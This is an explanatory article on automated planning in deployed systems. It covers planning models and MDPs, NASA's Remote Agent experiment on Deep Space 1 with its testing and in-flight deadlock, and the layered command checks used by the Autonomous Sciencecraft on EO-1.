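# AI planning in underwater vehicles, drones, air traffic and satellites: safety in real deployments

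## What an AI planner is and where planners are in use

An AI planner is software that searches for a combination of actions that reaches a goal. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) describes planning as using a model to predict what possible actions would do and searching over the alternatives. Engineers usually write the model, which specifies what the machine can do and what each action changes. Planners of this kind have commanded a spacecraft, steered underwater gliders through the North Sea and recommended which airline flights to reroute.

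### A plan for one photograph

Suppose a satellite has to photograph a volcano and send the picture to a ground station. Three facts matter: where the satellite points (at the Sun, the volcano or the station), whether its camera is off or warm, and where the picture is (not yet taken, in memory or on the ground). A state is one combination of these values, so there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 states. At the start, the satellite points at the Sun with its camera off. The goal is a condition that the final state must meet, here that the picture is on the ground.

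A planner's domain model describes the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can begin, and effects, which are true afterwards. A more detailed model also gives the time each action takes and the resources it consumes.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Turn to a target | Satellite points elsewhere | Satellite points at the target |
| Warm up the camera | Camera is off | Camera is warm |
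| Take the picture | Satellite points at the volcano; camera is warm | Picture is in memory |
| Switch off the camera | Camera is warm | Camera is off |
| Send the picture | Satellite points at the station; camera is off; picture is in memory | Picture is on the ground |

This satellite can send only when its camera is off, because the camera and the radio cannot draw power at the same time. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when that action starts. The shortest plan here has six steps: turn to the volcano, warm up the camera, take the picture, switch off the camera, turn to the station, and send. The warm-up could also come before the first turn, and the second turn could come before the camera is switched off, so there are four plans of this length. A planner that only counts actions rates all four equally. A planner that also models battery use would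 keep the camera on for as short a time as possible.

Researchers have long used a close relative of this problem as a benchmark. In the version that *TALplanner in IPC-2002* (2011) describes, there are several satellites, each with several instruments but only enough power to run one at a time, and an instrument must be calibrated against a known target before it can take an image. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) adds that switching an instrument on cancels its calibration, so each switch to another instrument requires a new calibration before the next image. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) prints the domain in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 so that different teams' planners could compete on the same problems. A PDDL domain file declares the kinds of object, the facts that can be true of them and the actions.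 The initial state and the goal go into a separate problem file, so the same domain file can be used for thousands of requests.

*Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) formally defines planning using a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a function γ, where γ(s, a) is the single state that results from taking action a in state s. If s does not meet the preconditions of action a, γ(s, a) is undefined. A plan solves the problem if, according to γ, taking its actions in order from the initial state leads to a goal state.

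The word "single" reflects an assumption that outcomes are certain. Nau lists others that usually come with it: nothing changes except through the actor's own actions, actions happen one at a time, time is not modeled, and the whole state is visible. Most of these assumptions fail for real satellites. The camera can warm up while the satellite turns, and the station may be in view for only a few minutes. Temporal planning drops two of the assumptions by allowing actions to overlap and to have durations and deadlines.

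The other difficulty is the number of states. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles it, so twenty more facts would turn the 18 states above into almost 19 million. Planners therefore generate states as they search outward from the initial state, rather than listing them all beforehand. They decide which states to explore first by estimating how far each is from the goal.

### Carrying out the plan, and making another

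A second program, the executive, carries out the plan step by step and reports success or failure. The planner uses what Ghallab and colleagues call descriptive models, which give the conditions and effects of an action, while the executive uses operational models, which give the commands that perform it. The planner's model has one line in a table for "warm up the camera", but the executive may have to close a switch, wait four minutes, read a thermometer and try the backup heater if the reading is too low. The planner's model leaves out these details because a search through every switch and thermometer reading would take far too long.

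If the warm-up fails after the satellite has turned to the volcano, the executive reports the failure and the planner starts again from the current state. The new plan leaves out the first turn, which has already happened. Making a new plan during operation because the goal or the situation has changed is called replanning. Ghallab and colleagues write that "replanning is normal and should be embedded in the design of an actor", and vehicles in open water or busy airspace probably can't avoid it.

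Systems commonly plan only some way ahead, perform one or more actions, observe the result and plan again, which keeps each search small. However, a short-sighted plan can lead to a state from which no plan reaches the goal. If the camera's switch jams in the "on" position, for example, no sequence of actions in the table will send the picture down, and the planner can only report that. If warm-ups are known to jam the switch occasionally, that risk should be weighed before the first warm-up.

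### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

Replanning handles minor failures well but serious ones badly, because it begins only after the damage is done. *Planning with Probabilistic Models* (Nau, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can take a road at a cost of 5. With probability 0.05, the road leads straight to the goal; otherwise, the robot must spend another 300 to reach it. A planner that assumes each action's outcome is certain can treat the lucky result as one it can choose. It then finds a plan of cost 5 and takes the road, even though a detour has a far lower average cost.

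The other family of planners includes the probabilities in the model. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probability of each outcome of each action, and costs. Its solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the machine may be in, rather than a plan, which is one fixed sequence of actions. The policy therefore already includes a response for when an action turns out badly.

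The best policy has the lowest expected cost, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines that cost. In the form that Nau (2025), in *Probabilistic Representation and Acting*, uses, V\* is 0 in a goal state, and in every other state

$$V^*(s)=\min_{a\in A(s)}\;\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[\mathrm{cost}(s,a,s')+V^*(s')\bigr]$$

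Here s is the current state and A(s) is the set of actions whose preconditions hold in it. Pr(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in s leads to state s′, and the sum Σ runs over every s′ that might result. The term cost(s, a, s′) is how much that step uses of whatever the engineers want to save, such as time or energy. V\*(s) is the lowest expected total cost of getting from s to the goal, so V\*(s′) is the lowest expected cost of the steps that remain. The min takes the smallest sum over the actions in A(s), and the policy records the action that gives it for that state.

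Suppose the satellite can warm up its camera in two ways. A quick warm-up takes 1 minute and works half the time; when it fails, the camera is still off. A slow warm-up takes 5 minutes and always works. If V is the expected time in minutes to warm the camera by repeating the quick warm-up, then V = 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × V, which gives V = 2. This average of 2 minutes is shorter than the slow warm-up's 5, so the policy is to repeat the quick warm-up until it works.

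Nau calls a solution "safe" if it reaches the goal with probability 1, even if it causes harm along the way. The quick warm-up qualifies because the chance that it fails for ever is zero. A delivery drone's policy would also qualify if it always got the parcel to the door but grazed rooftops. The planner takes harm into account only if the engineers forbid certain actions or assign the harm a penalty, and the size of the penalty matters. If they set the penalty for losing the camera at 1,000 minutes, a one-in-10,000 chance of burning it out adds a tenth of a minute to an attempt's expected time, including the penalty, and the planner will repeatedly accept that risk.

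One standard way to solve the equation, value iteration, starts from a guess of V for every state and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. The guess greatly affects how many rounds this takes. On a map of five places, Nau starts from zero everywhere, and the estimates for one junction in the first four rounds are 1, 3, 5 and 7, although the true value is 101. When the starting guess is the cost of the lowest-cost path, the method finishes in two rounds. Each round also visits every state, which becomes impractical for large problems. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, avoids doing this work in flight by using tables computed long beforehand. Planners for underwater gliders can instead search outward from where the vehicle has just surfaced.

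### Which faults belong to the planner

Sensing and motor control happen outside the planner. In *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso assign both to an execution platform, which turns sensor signals into features of the world and commands into motion, while the planner relies on models of how those commands work. Perception supplies the state from which the planner starts its search, and low-level control carries out physical actions such as turning a satellite.

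The distinction matters when diagnosing a failure, because a missing photograph can have several causes. If the star tracker reports the wrong orientation, the planner starts from a false state and the fault lies in perception. If the satellite overshoots the volcano, the fault lies in low-level control. If the executive waits for a confirmation that never arrives, the plan may have been good. The planner is at fault when its search runs out of time or returns a sequence of actions that violates its own model.

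Faults in the domain model also belong to the planner's side, and they are harder to spot. If the last row of the table above lacked "camera is off", the planner would omit the step that switches the camera off and produce a five-step plan. That plan would be correct according to the model but would fail in orbit. Improving the search would not catch the error, because the search takes the model as given. Nau (2025) notes in *Introduction* that hand-written models take a lot of work to write and debug, and are sensitive to their writers' initial assumptions.

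In practice, the boundary between planning and control is not always clear. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (Darvariu, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes gliders on which the planner picks the direction of the next dive and separate onboard software carries it out. A glider cannot communicate or fix its position precisely until it surfaces. If it surfaces far from the predicted spot, the forecast of ocean currents, the planner's model of the glider's motion or the control software may have contributed, and a single surfacing position is not enough to tell which.

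### What "deployed" means, and where planners are in use

Engineers and officials use "deployed" for at least four situations, and the word promises something different in each.

NASA's Remote Agent, a planner with its own executive and fault diagnosis, commanded the operational spacecraft Deep Space 1 in an experiment during one week in May 1999. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that ground operators could end the experiment through a separate program that cut the planner off from the flight software. An experiment this short shows that a planner can run a real machine under close supervision, but it provides little evidence about rare failures.

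In routine use, a planner works every day, as in delivery drones that plan their own routes. Over that many hours of operation, rare failures can appear. The glider campaigns fall between experiment and routine use. Their two deployments covered about 1,000 km over about three months in total, and also collected data for oceanographers.

Some planners in use only advise staff. One example is SMART, a traffic-planning tool of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its recommendations go through a national command center to local managers, who decide whether to act on them, according to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, according to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*. A good record for such a tool reflects both the tool and its users, so it does not show how the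 planner would perform alone.

Finally, certified equipment has satisfied a regulator that it meets a written standard before entering service. ACAS X is the main example among planners. Of the four uses of the word, only certification implies that outsiders have examined the design.

| Setting and example | Acts or advises | Time for a person to intervene | Worst outcome | Kind of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
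| Underwater: gliders of Darvariu and colleagues | Acts | 5–10 minutes at the surface, every few hours; none during a dive | Loss of the glider | Between experiment and routine use |
| Unmanned aircraft: delivery drones | Acts | Seconds, if a remote pilot is watching | Collision with a crewed aircraft, or a fall onto people | Routine use |
| Air traffic control: SMART | Advises managers | Usually hours, before departure | Overloaded airspace and long delays | Advice to staff |
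| Aircraft cockpits: ACAS X | Advises pilots | Seconds | Mid-air collision | Certified equipment |
| Taxiing: route and departure-time advisories | Advises controllers | Seconds to minutes | Collision on a runway | Advice to staff |
| Satellites: Remote Agent | Acts | Whenever the radio link is up | Loss of the spacecraft | Short experiment |
| Satellites: avoiding close approaches | Acts | Hours to days | Collision and a cloud of debris | Routine use |

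An advisory is a recommendation that a person or another system may accept or reject. The option to reject it protects against a bad plan only to the extent that someone has the time and information to judge the plan. A manager considering a SMART reroute can check the weather and call a colleague. A pilot who receives an ACAS X advisory has only seconds to respond and is trained to comply, so in practice the planner's choice is close to final.

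A person also cannot always use the time in the third column. Darvariu and colleagues note that satellite transfers to a surfaced glider often fail several times in a row in bad weather. The glider then dives on the last instructions it received, which may be well out of date.

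## Planning on board a spacecraft: the Remote Agent and its deadlock

Ground teams traditionally command a spacecraft with a timed list of instructions, which they check against every operating rule before sending. On Deep Space 1, NASA's Remote Agent worked from goals instead. According to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the experiment's list had only two goals: spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The software had to work out everything else, such as which way to turn and when, using at most 45% of a 20 MHz processor. The spacecraft was nearly 120 million km from Earth, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's press release *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, so a radio signal took almost seven minutes to reach it.

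### From goals to commands

The Remote Agent consisted of four programs.

| Program | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Mission manager | The list of goals for the whole experiment; the spacecraft's predicted state, from the executive | A planning problem for the next day or so |
| Planner/scheduler | The planning problem; asteroids to photograph, from the navigation software; turn durations, from the attitude-control software | A plan with flexible start times |
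| Executive | The plan; the state of each device, from Livingstone | Commands to the flight software; requests for a repair or a new plan |
| Livingstone (fault diagnosis) | A copy of each command; simplified sensor readings | The likeliest state of each device; repair actions, one at a time |

Suppose the plan calls for a photograph and the executive sends the command to switch on the camera. Livingstone uses its own model of the hardware to predict what the switch and current sensors should read. If the readings differ, it searches for the most likely combination of working and failed parts that would explain them, and suggests a repair to the executive, such as sending the command again. The plan stays in force as long as the repair fits into the time allotted to the step. If no repair works, the executive discards the rest of the plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state and requests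 a new plan for the hardware that still works.

The mission's ordinary flight software remained in place beneath the Remote Agent, and either the ground or the spacecraft's own fault protection could shut the Remote Agent down with a single command. The team set the Remote Agent's fault thresholds slightly below those of the fault protection, so that it had the first chance to fix a problem. Nayak and colleagues saw two remaining ways it could harm the spacecraft. It could use up memory, processor time or radio capacity, or it could issue improper commands. They tested the first by running a script designed to use up those resources. For the second, engineers read through logs of the normal scenarios, and a program checked the commands against the flight rules.

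### Building a plan on timelines

A spacecraft does several things at once, so a single sequence of steps does not represent its plan well. In *Planning in Interplanetary Space*, Jónsson, Morris and colleagues (2000) describe a plan as a set of parallel timelines, one for each changing attribute of the spacecraft, such as its attitude (orientation) or the state of its engine. Each timeline is an unbroken sequence of tokens, and each token is one activity or condition with a start time, an end time and parameters.

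```
Attitude | turn A to B |          hold B            | turn B to C |
Engine   |    standby      |  thrust along B  |      standby      |
                          time -->
```

For each type of token, the domain model lists the other tokens that must accompany it. The rule for thrusting requires engine standby immediately before and after, a constant attitude throughout, and 2,416 watts of power. From rules like this, the planner builds up the plan above:

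1. The goal "thrust along B" starts without a place on any timeline. The planner inserts it between two standby tokens on the engine timeline.
2. Thrusting requires "hold B" around it. No such token exists yet, so the planner adds one to the attitude timeline.
3. "Hold B" requires a turn that ends at B. The planner adds the turn and gets its duration from the attitude-control software.
4. The turn requires a token that holds the starting attitude, A. The initial state contains one, so the planner links the two.

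Jónsson and colleagues use "flaw" for anything still unsettled, such as a token without a place or a requirement that no token meets. The planner picks a flaw and one way to resolve it, then works out what this implies for all the linked times and values. If some variable then has no possible value left, the planner backtracks, undoing its latest choice and trying the next option. The search ends when every token has the other tokens it requires and only the times remain open.

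The times stay open on purpose. Suppose the first turn starts at 10:00 and should take 20 minutes, the engine must thrust for an hour, and the second turn must begin by 12:00. If *h* is the end of the first turn, *s* the start of thrusting and *c* the start of the second turn, all in minutes after 10:00, then

$$s \ge h,\qquad s+60 \le c,\qquad c \le 120$$

With *h* = 20, thrusting may start at any time from 10:20 to 11:00. If the turn takes 35 minutes, a plan with a fixed start of 10:20 fails, but the flexible plan still works with a start between 10:35 and 11:00. Each constraint limits only a single time or the gap between two times, so the arithmetic is fast enough for the executive to redo during the flight.

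### Searches that run out of time

Undoing the latest choice first is simple to program, but it can waste a great deal of time, a problem engineers call thrashing. Suppose the planner makes a bad choice at step 3 and the contradiction appears only at step 14. The planner then goes back through the alternatives for steps 13, 12, 11 and so on before it reconsiders step 3. With two options at each of the ten steps in between, it may have to try 1,024 combinations, none of which can work.

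To speed up the search, the team wrote rules by hand that set which flaw the planner resolved first and which options it tried. Some rules removed options altogether, so the version that flew, unlike the basic search, was not guaranteed to find a plan if one existed. Jónsson and colleagues report an example in which a plan with 154 tokens took 649 search steps, of which about 415 were unavoidable. Even with these rules, plans took 50 to 90 minutes to generate on the flight processor.

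If the search runs out of time after a fault, the spacecraft stays in standby. This is safe for a while on a quiet cruise between planets but would be dangerous during a maneuver that cannot wait, such as entering orbit. Bernard and colleagues themselves judged the planner unsuitable for situations that need an answer within seconds or a few minutes.

### Testing on six platforms

The most realistic testbeds were scarce and ran no faster than real time, and the team completed only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. The team therefore tested most situations on cheap simulators and only a few on the realistic hardware.

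| Platform | Hardware | Speed | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babybed | Ordinary processor; the team's own simulators | 7 × real time | About 200 variations of the planner's goals and initial state; hundreds of likely faults; 20 scenarios for the whole system |
| Radbed | Flight-type processor; the team's own simulators | Real time | The same suites |
| Papabed | Flight-type processor; the mission's official simulators | Real time | The six likeliest or most damaging fault scenarios |
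| Hotbench | Flight-type processor; spare flight hardware | Real time | Normal scenarios; limits on resource use |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | Flight-type processor; spare flight hardware | Real time | Normal scenarios; limits on resource use |
| Spacecraft | Flight hardware | Real time | The experiment itself |

Nayak and colleagues count over 800 bugs found and fixed in six months on the two simplest platforms. The six scenarios then run on Papabed revealed no bugs. The project's formal database covers two years but holds only 580 problem reports, probably because developers often fixed bugs without filing a report. The planner accounted for 233 of these, more than any other part. Of the 233, 211 came from the main test period in 1998 and 22 from 1999, after formal testing had ended. Most of the 22 were searches that ran out of time.

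Checking the results took longer than running the tests. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes two automatic checks: whether a plan appeared in time, and whether it obeyed rules that spacecraft engineers had reviewed. Neither check gave the reason for a failure, so a person had to find it by reading the record of the search. One cycle of 289 cases took nearly six work-weeks.

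### Why the tests missed the hard cases

Smith and colleagues described the planner's input with 20 parameters, including the start time, the condition of the camera and the duration of turns. With just three values each, these would give about 3.5 billion combinations. The testers instead used pairwise coverage, in which every value of one parameter occurs at least once with every value of each other parameter. This took 126 cases. Another 119 cases each changed one parameter of a case known to work, so that the cause of a failure would be obvious. Together the two sets caught 88% of the known bugs that led to wrong or missing plans.

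One of the bugs they missed depended on the engine's start-up time *u*, the duration *d* of the turn from the thrust direction to the first asteroid, and the time *w* until the next opportunity to photograph asteroids. In a simplified version, the engine can thrust before the photographs only if *u* + *d* < *w*, and planning gets hard as *u* + *d* and *w* get closer. If each quantity has three possible values, there are 27 combinations, but nine tests can cover every pair of values, leaving 18 combinations untested. If the bug appears only when the longest start-up and the longest turn coincide with the nearest opportunity, those nine tests can easily miss it, even though they include every two of those values together. The testers found this bug by luck while integrating the software.

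The tests also had a gap because some values were poorly chosen. The longest turn in the test suite was 20 minutes, whereas real turns could take over an hour. The attitude-control software calculated the duration of a turn from the two directions and the spacecraft's position at the time, and nobody would know the exact trajectory before the flight. The testers therefore had to guess a range, and they guessed too low. Pairwise coverage cannot make up for that, since it only combines the values it is given.

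The team had tested a six-day experiment, but in March 1999 the mission's managers ruled that the camera must stay on because they worried about the thermal effects of switching it off. They also cut thrusting from about four days to 12 hours to keep the spacecraft on course for an asteroid. The team compressed the experiment into two days. The six-day version had idle time between activities, so the planner could usually place each new activity without disturbing the others. In the two-day version, it often had to backtrack, and some searches ran out of time.

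It was too late to rebuild the test suite, so the team concentrated on testing whether the planner could replan at an arbitrary moment. A new plan might have to start at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. The engineers used their knowledge of the domain model to choose 25 boundary times at which the structure of the plan would change, for instance because an activity no longer fitted. They ran 88 tests at, near and between those times. The tests exposed two new bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of start times, or some 14 minutes of the two days. The team wrote procedures for continuing the experiment if that happened.

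Test for test, these 88 seem to have been more useful than the pairwise suite, because they targeted places where the planner's behavior changes. However, the method relied on engineers who knew the model in detail and a model that was no longer changing.

### The freeze on late fixes

From January 1999, a board of senior team members examined each proposed change to the software line by line and voted on it. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. Every fix altered software that had already been through several rounds of testing, and by then there was no time to repeat them. The board increasingly chose to fly the old software in a scenario chosen so that the bug would not arise, rather than fly a corrected version with little evidence that it worked as a whole.

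This is a reasonable trade when engineers understand a bug well enough to avoid it, but it offers no protection against bugs that nobody has found.

### The flight

The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, starting on May 10, 1999. On May 6, a fault put Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project also took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid encounter in July. With one week left, it skipped a 12-hour warm-up that would have used a plan made on the ground and went straight to the two-day scenario.

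The Remote Agent took over at about 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, May 17. Almost at once, a simple graph of the planner's progress showed the engineers much more backtracking than in a ground test the day before, under what they believed were identical conditions. The planner nevertheless produced a correct plan. It had backtracked more because the spacecraft and the testbed had different files of asteroid targets, so it was solving a slightly different problem. Nayak and colleagues present this as proof that the planner could handle last-minute changes to its goals. It was also a lapse in preparation, since a rehearsal is less useful when its inputs differ from the real ones. Bernard and colleagues admit that their own unease resembled the objections of people who distrust autonomy.

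Over the next few hours, the team simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, and the planner made a new plan that left the camera on. The spacecraft turned toward its asteroids, took pictures and started the ion engine. Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the engineers noticed that the engine had not stopped when it should have. Messages from the spacecraft showed that the Remote Agent was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect more information and then ended the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives met.

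### Two threads waiting for each other

By late afternoon the engineers had found the fault. It lay in the executive, in two threads (parts of a program that run side by side and take turns on the processor). Each thread waited for a signal, did some work and then signaled the other. A counter recorded how many times each signal had occurred, so that a thread would not go to sleep if a new signal had arrived while it was busy. The code below is simplified from the version in Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*:

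```
Thread A, repeated forever:             Thread B, repeated forever:
  if no new signal 1 since last look:     send signal 1
      sleep until signal 1                if no new signal 2 since last look:
  note the count of signal 1                  sleep until signal 2
  send signal 2                           note the count of signal 2
```

The weak point is the gap between "if" and "sleep". The deadlock needs this order of events:

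| Step | Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds no new signal 1, so will sleep next | |
| 2 | | Sends signal 1; nobody is asleep yet, so it wakes nobody |
| 3 | | Finds no new signal 2 and sleeps until signal 2 |
| 4 | Sleeps until signal 1 | |

Now A sleeps until B sends signal 1, and B sleeps until A sends signal 2, so neither ever wakes. This state, in which each thread waits for the other, is a deadlock. The bug that caused it is a race condition, meaning that its effect depends on which thread acts first. The standard remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code during which no other thread may run. Putting the check and the sleep inside one would have prevented the deadlock, but the programmers had left it out.

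The plan was sound and included the end of thrusting, but the executive never reached the command to stop. Jónsson and colleagues write that the planner "performed flawlessly", which fits the evidence.

The bug had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). If flight conditions had matched those on the ground, this would put the chance of a deadlock below about 1 in 1,000 per run, with 95% confidence. But the order in which threads run depends on the operating system and the processor's other work, and small differences can make a rare order common. Thousands of test runs on the ground may therefore repeat the same few orders.

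### The refused patch and the second run

The team wrote a patch on Tuesday. Overnight it designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and tested the two together on Papabed. The project's managers accepted the scenario on Wednesday but rejected the patch.

They said the patch had not been tested enough, the same reason the board had given for rejecting late fixes. They also thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours, but that estimate came from the ground tests, which had just failed to predict the first one. The decision still looks sound, because the consequences of a second deadlock were known and mild, while a faulty patch could have caused a new problem. The spacecraft had stayed healthy during the first deadlock, the ground could switch the Remote Agent off, and the team had prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives anyway.

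The engineers diagnosed the bug from a distance, but the software that ran on Friday still contained it. Some later accounts, such as the blog post *Very Remote Debugging*, wrongly say that the team fixed the running code in space.

The second run began at 7:15 a.m. on May 21 and lasted about six hours. The deadlock did not return, but another fault appeared. A message about the state of the ion engine was lost between the flight software and the Remote Agent, so the Remote Agent halted the engine's start-up sequence and from then on had a wrong record of the engine's state. The error did no harm, and the run continued through three simulated failures: an electronics unit that needed a reset, a faulty sensor and a stuck thruster valve. Bernard and colleagues had known that a lost message could have this effect. Sending the readings at regular intervals would have prevented it, but they had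 considered that beyond the scope of an experiment.

The team reported that it had met 100% of its objectives, which were to demonstrate each of a set of capabilities at least once, such as replanning after a failure or rejecting a goal that could not be met. The objectives did not include a level of reliability. Two software faults occurred in about 35 hours of operation, which is poor reliability.

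### What model checking had found two years earlier

Model checking uses a computer to search all of a system's possible behaviors for one that breaks a stated rule. It suits race conditions because it covers every order in which events can occur. Two threads of four steps each can interleave in 70 ways, and two threads of ten steps each in 184,756. A test run tries only one of these orders, without control over which. A model checker saves effort by recognizing states it has already visited, and it prints the sequence of steps that leads to any violation.

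In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues applied the model checker SPIN to the part of the Remote Agent's executive that managed locks. A task that needs the camera on, for example, locks that condition so that no other task can switch the camera off. A background program compares the locks with the actual state of the spacecraft and interrupts the affected tasks if a locked condition fails.

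SPIN cannot read Lisp, the language of the Remote Agent, and the full program had far too many states to search. The researchers therefore rewrote about 3,000 lines of Lisp by hand as a 500-line model with only a few tasks and conditions. They then stated two rules. The first was that a task must release all its locks before it ends. The second can be written in temporal logic, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually":

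$$\Box\,(\text{condition broken} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{tasks informed})$$

Whenever a locked condition fails, every task that depends on it must eventually be notified. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds.

They exposed five errors. One broke the first rule, three broke the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. In one of the errors, the background program checked for new events, found none, and then missed any event that arrived just before it went to sleep. The same gap between checking and sleeping stopped the Remote Agent in flight two years later. The researchers had recommended the right fix, which was to put the two steps in a critical section.

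Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why this did not prevent the deadlock. They had set out to evaluate model checking, not to approve the Remote Agent, and had neither the task nor the resources to examine the rest of the executive. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after the study had ended. Verification had found the same mistake in another place. Pecheur, in *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, describes this as finding the bug itself "two years ago". Nobody seems to have searched new code for the pattern, although that would have taken far less work than a second study.

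After the deadlock, the same group tested whether its tools could have caught it. On the Friday of the second run, the researchers received the executive's source code without being told where the bug was. Some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others turned these into a small Java model, which a new tool translated for the model checker SPIN. By Sunday morning, SPIN had confirmed the deadlock they suspected from reading the code. The result is impressive, but the test was not entirely blind, because the group had heard that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and its members recognized the pattern from 1997.

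In an interview with Bell in *LISP in Space*, Ron Garret, who led the work on the executive, says his team had designed a programming language to rule out race conditions and deadlocks, and had a formal proof that it did. Such a proof holds only for the code and properties it covers, and the flight showed that this one had left something out.

Bernard and colleagues concluded that they had tested the wrong things most thoroughly. Their test cases targeted the domain models, and the general-purpose programs that used those models were tested only as a by-product. They recommended formal verification for those programs, which is expensive, but the same programs can serve many missions, while each new spacecraft needs new models.

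### Success or political disaster

The engineers thought the flight had made the next such flight easier. Nayak and colleagues wrote that NASA missions had become more willing to deploy highly autonomous systems, and NASA made the Remote Agent co-winner of its 1999 Software of the Year award. In 2000, Bernard and colleagues listed groups that were building prototypes with the Remote Agent, for uses ranging from planetary rovers to making rocket fuel on Mars. This shows interest, but groups could build prototypes without committing to let the software control a spacecraft.

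Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, takes a much darker view, calling the experiment "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" and the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since. In his conversation with Bell, he describes four teams from three institutions with nobody in charge of the whole design. Bell adds that, because of delays in integrating their work, the Remote Agent was cut back from running the entire mission to a brief experiment. Garret also blames himself for antagonizing experienced spacecraft operators with his bluntness.

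The dates suggest that much of the damage came before the deadlock. The project cut the Remote Agent back to an experiment in March 1997, more than two years before the flight, when about $5 million of its eventual $8 million had already been spent. Both sides had reasons to see things as they did. The engineers were promoting their own work soon after a success, and Garret was looking back on a project that had ended badly for him. His claim is too strong if it covers all of NASA, which later put another planner on board Earth Observing-1, a satellite in Earth orbit. It is more plausible for missions to other planets, since he says no spacecraft on those missions had been under fully autonomous control again by 2012.

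## Stopping a bad command: checks beneath the planner

After the Remote Agent's flight of about 35 hours, NASA's next major onboard planner ran for years. The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), a software package from JPL, began flight tests on the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) in 2003 and became the satellite's main operations system in November 2004. ASE's designers expected errors in the planner, so they relied on two layers of software between the planner and the hardware, each of which could reject a command.

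### From an eruption to a second photograph

On May 7, 2004, EO-1 detected unusual heat at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, and arranged to photograph it again. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues give the times in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One*.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:40 | EO-1 photographs Mount Erebus |
| 13:50–14:18 | ASE copies the image from the recorder into memory |
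| 14:18–14:47 | Image analysis detects increased heat |
| 14:47–15:03 | The planner schedules a second photograph and drops one of another volcano, Stromboli |
| 15:58 | The ground receives a summary of the detection |
| 20:10 | EO-1 photographs Mount Erebus again |

With planning on the ground, a routine response would have taken 12 to 26 days.

The planner, CASPER, uses iterative repair. Unlike the Remote Agent's planner, which built up its plan piece by piece, CASPER starts with a full schedule that breaks some rules and fixes one conflict at a time. Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, give the example of new observations that overfill the recorder. Suppose the recorder has room for five images and the schedule contains six before the next downlink (transmission to the ground):

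1. CASPER lists the conflicts and picks one, here the overfull recorder.
2. It picks a kind of repair. It could add a downlink, delete an image or move an image.
3. If it picks a move, it chooses one of the six images and a new time after the downlink.
4. It updates the schedule and checks for conflicts again. The moved image may now overlap with another, which creates a new conflict to repair.
5. It stops when no conflicts remain.

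Each repair leaves most of the schedule unchanged, which saves computing time. That mattered on EO-1, where ASE could use only about 4 million instructions per second. But deleting an activity is often an easy repair, so CASPER can produce a schedule that breaks no rules and does little useful work.

The executive, SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), turns the activities that CASPER plans into commands. It checks the satellite's readings before a command to see whether the preconditions hold, just afterwards to confirm that the command was received, and again when the effect should have appeared. SCL reacts within seconds but generally does not model the future, while CASPER predicts the satellite's state hours ahead but takes tens of minutes to replan.

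EO-1's original flight software lies beneath both. It rejects dangerous commands from any source, including the ground, and can put the satellite into a safe mode. ASE's commands reach it through a single software bridge. Operators can close this bridge, much as the Remote Agent could be shut off with a single command.

Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Safe Agents in Space*, show how the layers guard against two hazards.

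| Layer | Instrument left on too long | Instrument exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| CASPER | Schedules "on" and "off" together, within the limit | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
| SCL | Times the instrument and switches it off | Refuses to start a turn while the covers are open |
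| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Enters safe mode if the covers are open and the instruments point near the Sun |

### Listing the hazards

The planner's model and the executive's model both had to contain the right limits. Hyperion, one of the two instruments, risked overheating if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues) describes how the team collected such limits from operating procedures. The team then had CASPER plan observations that EO-1 had already made and compared its commands with those sent from the ground. If two commands were in a different order, the model might be missing a rule.

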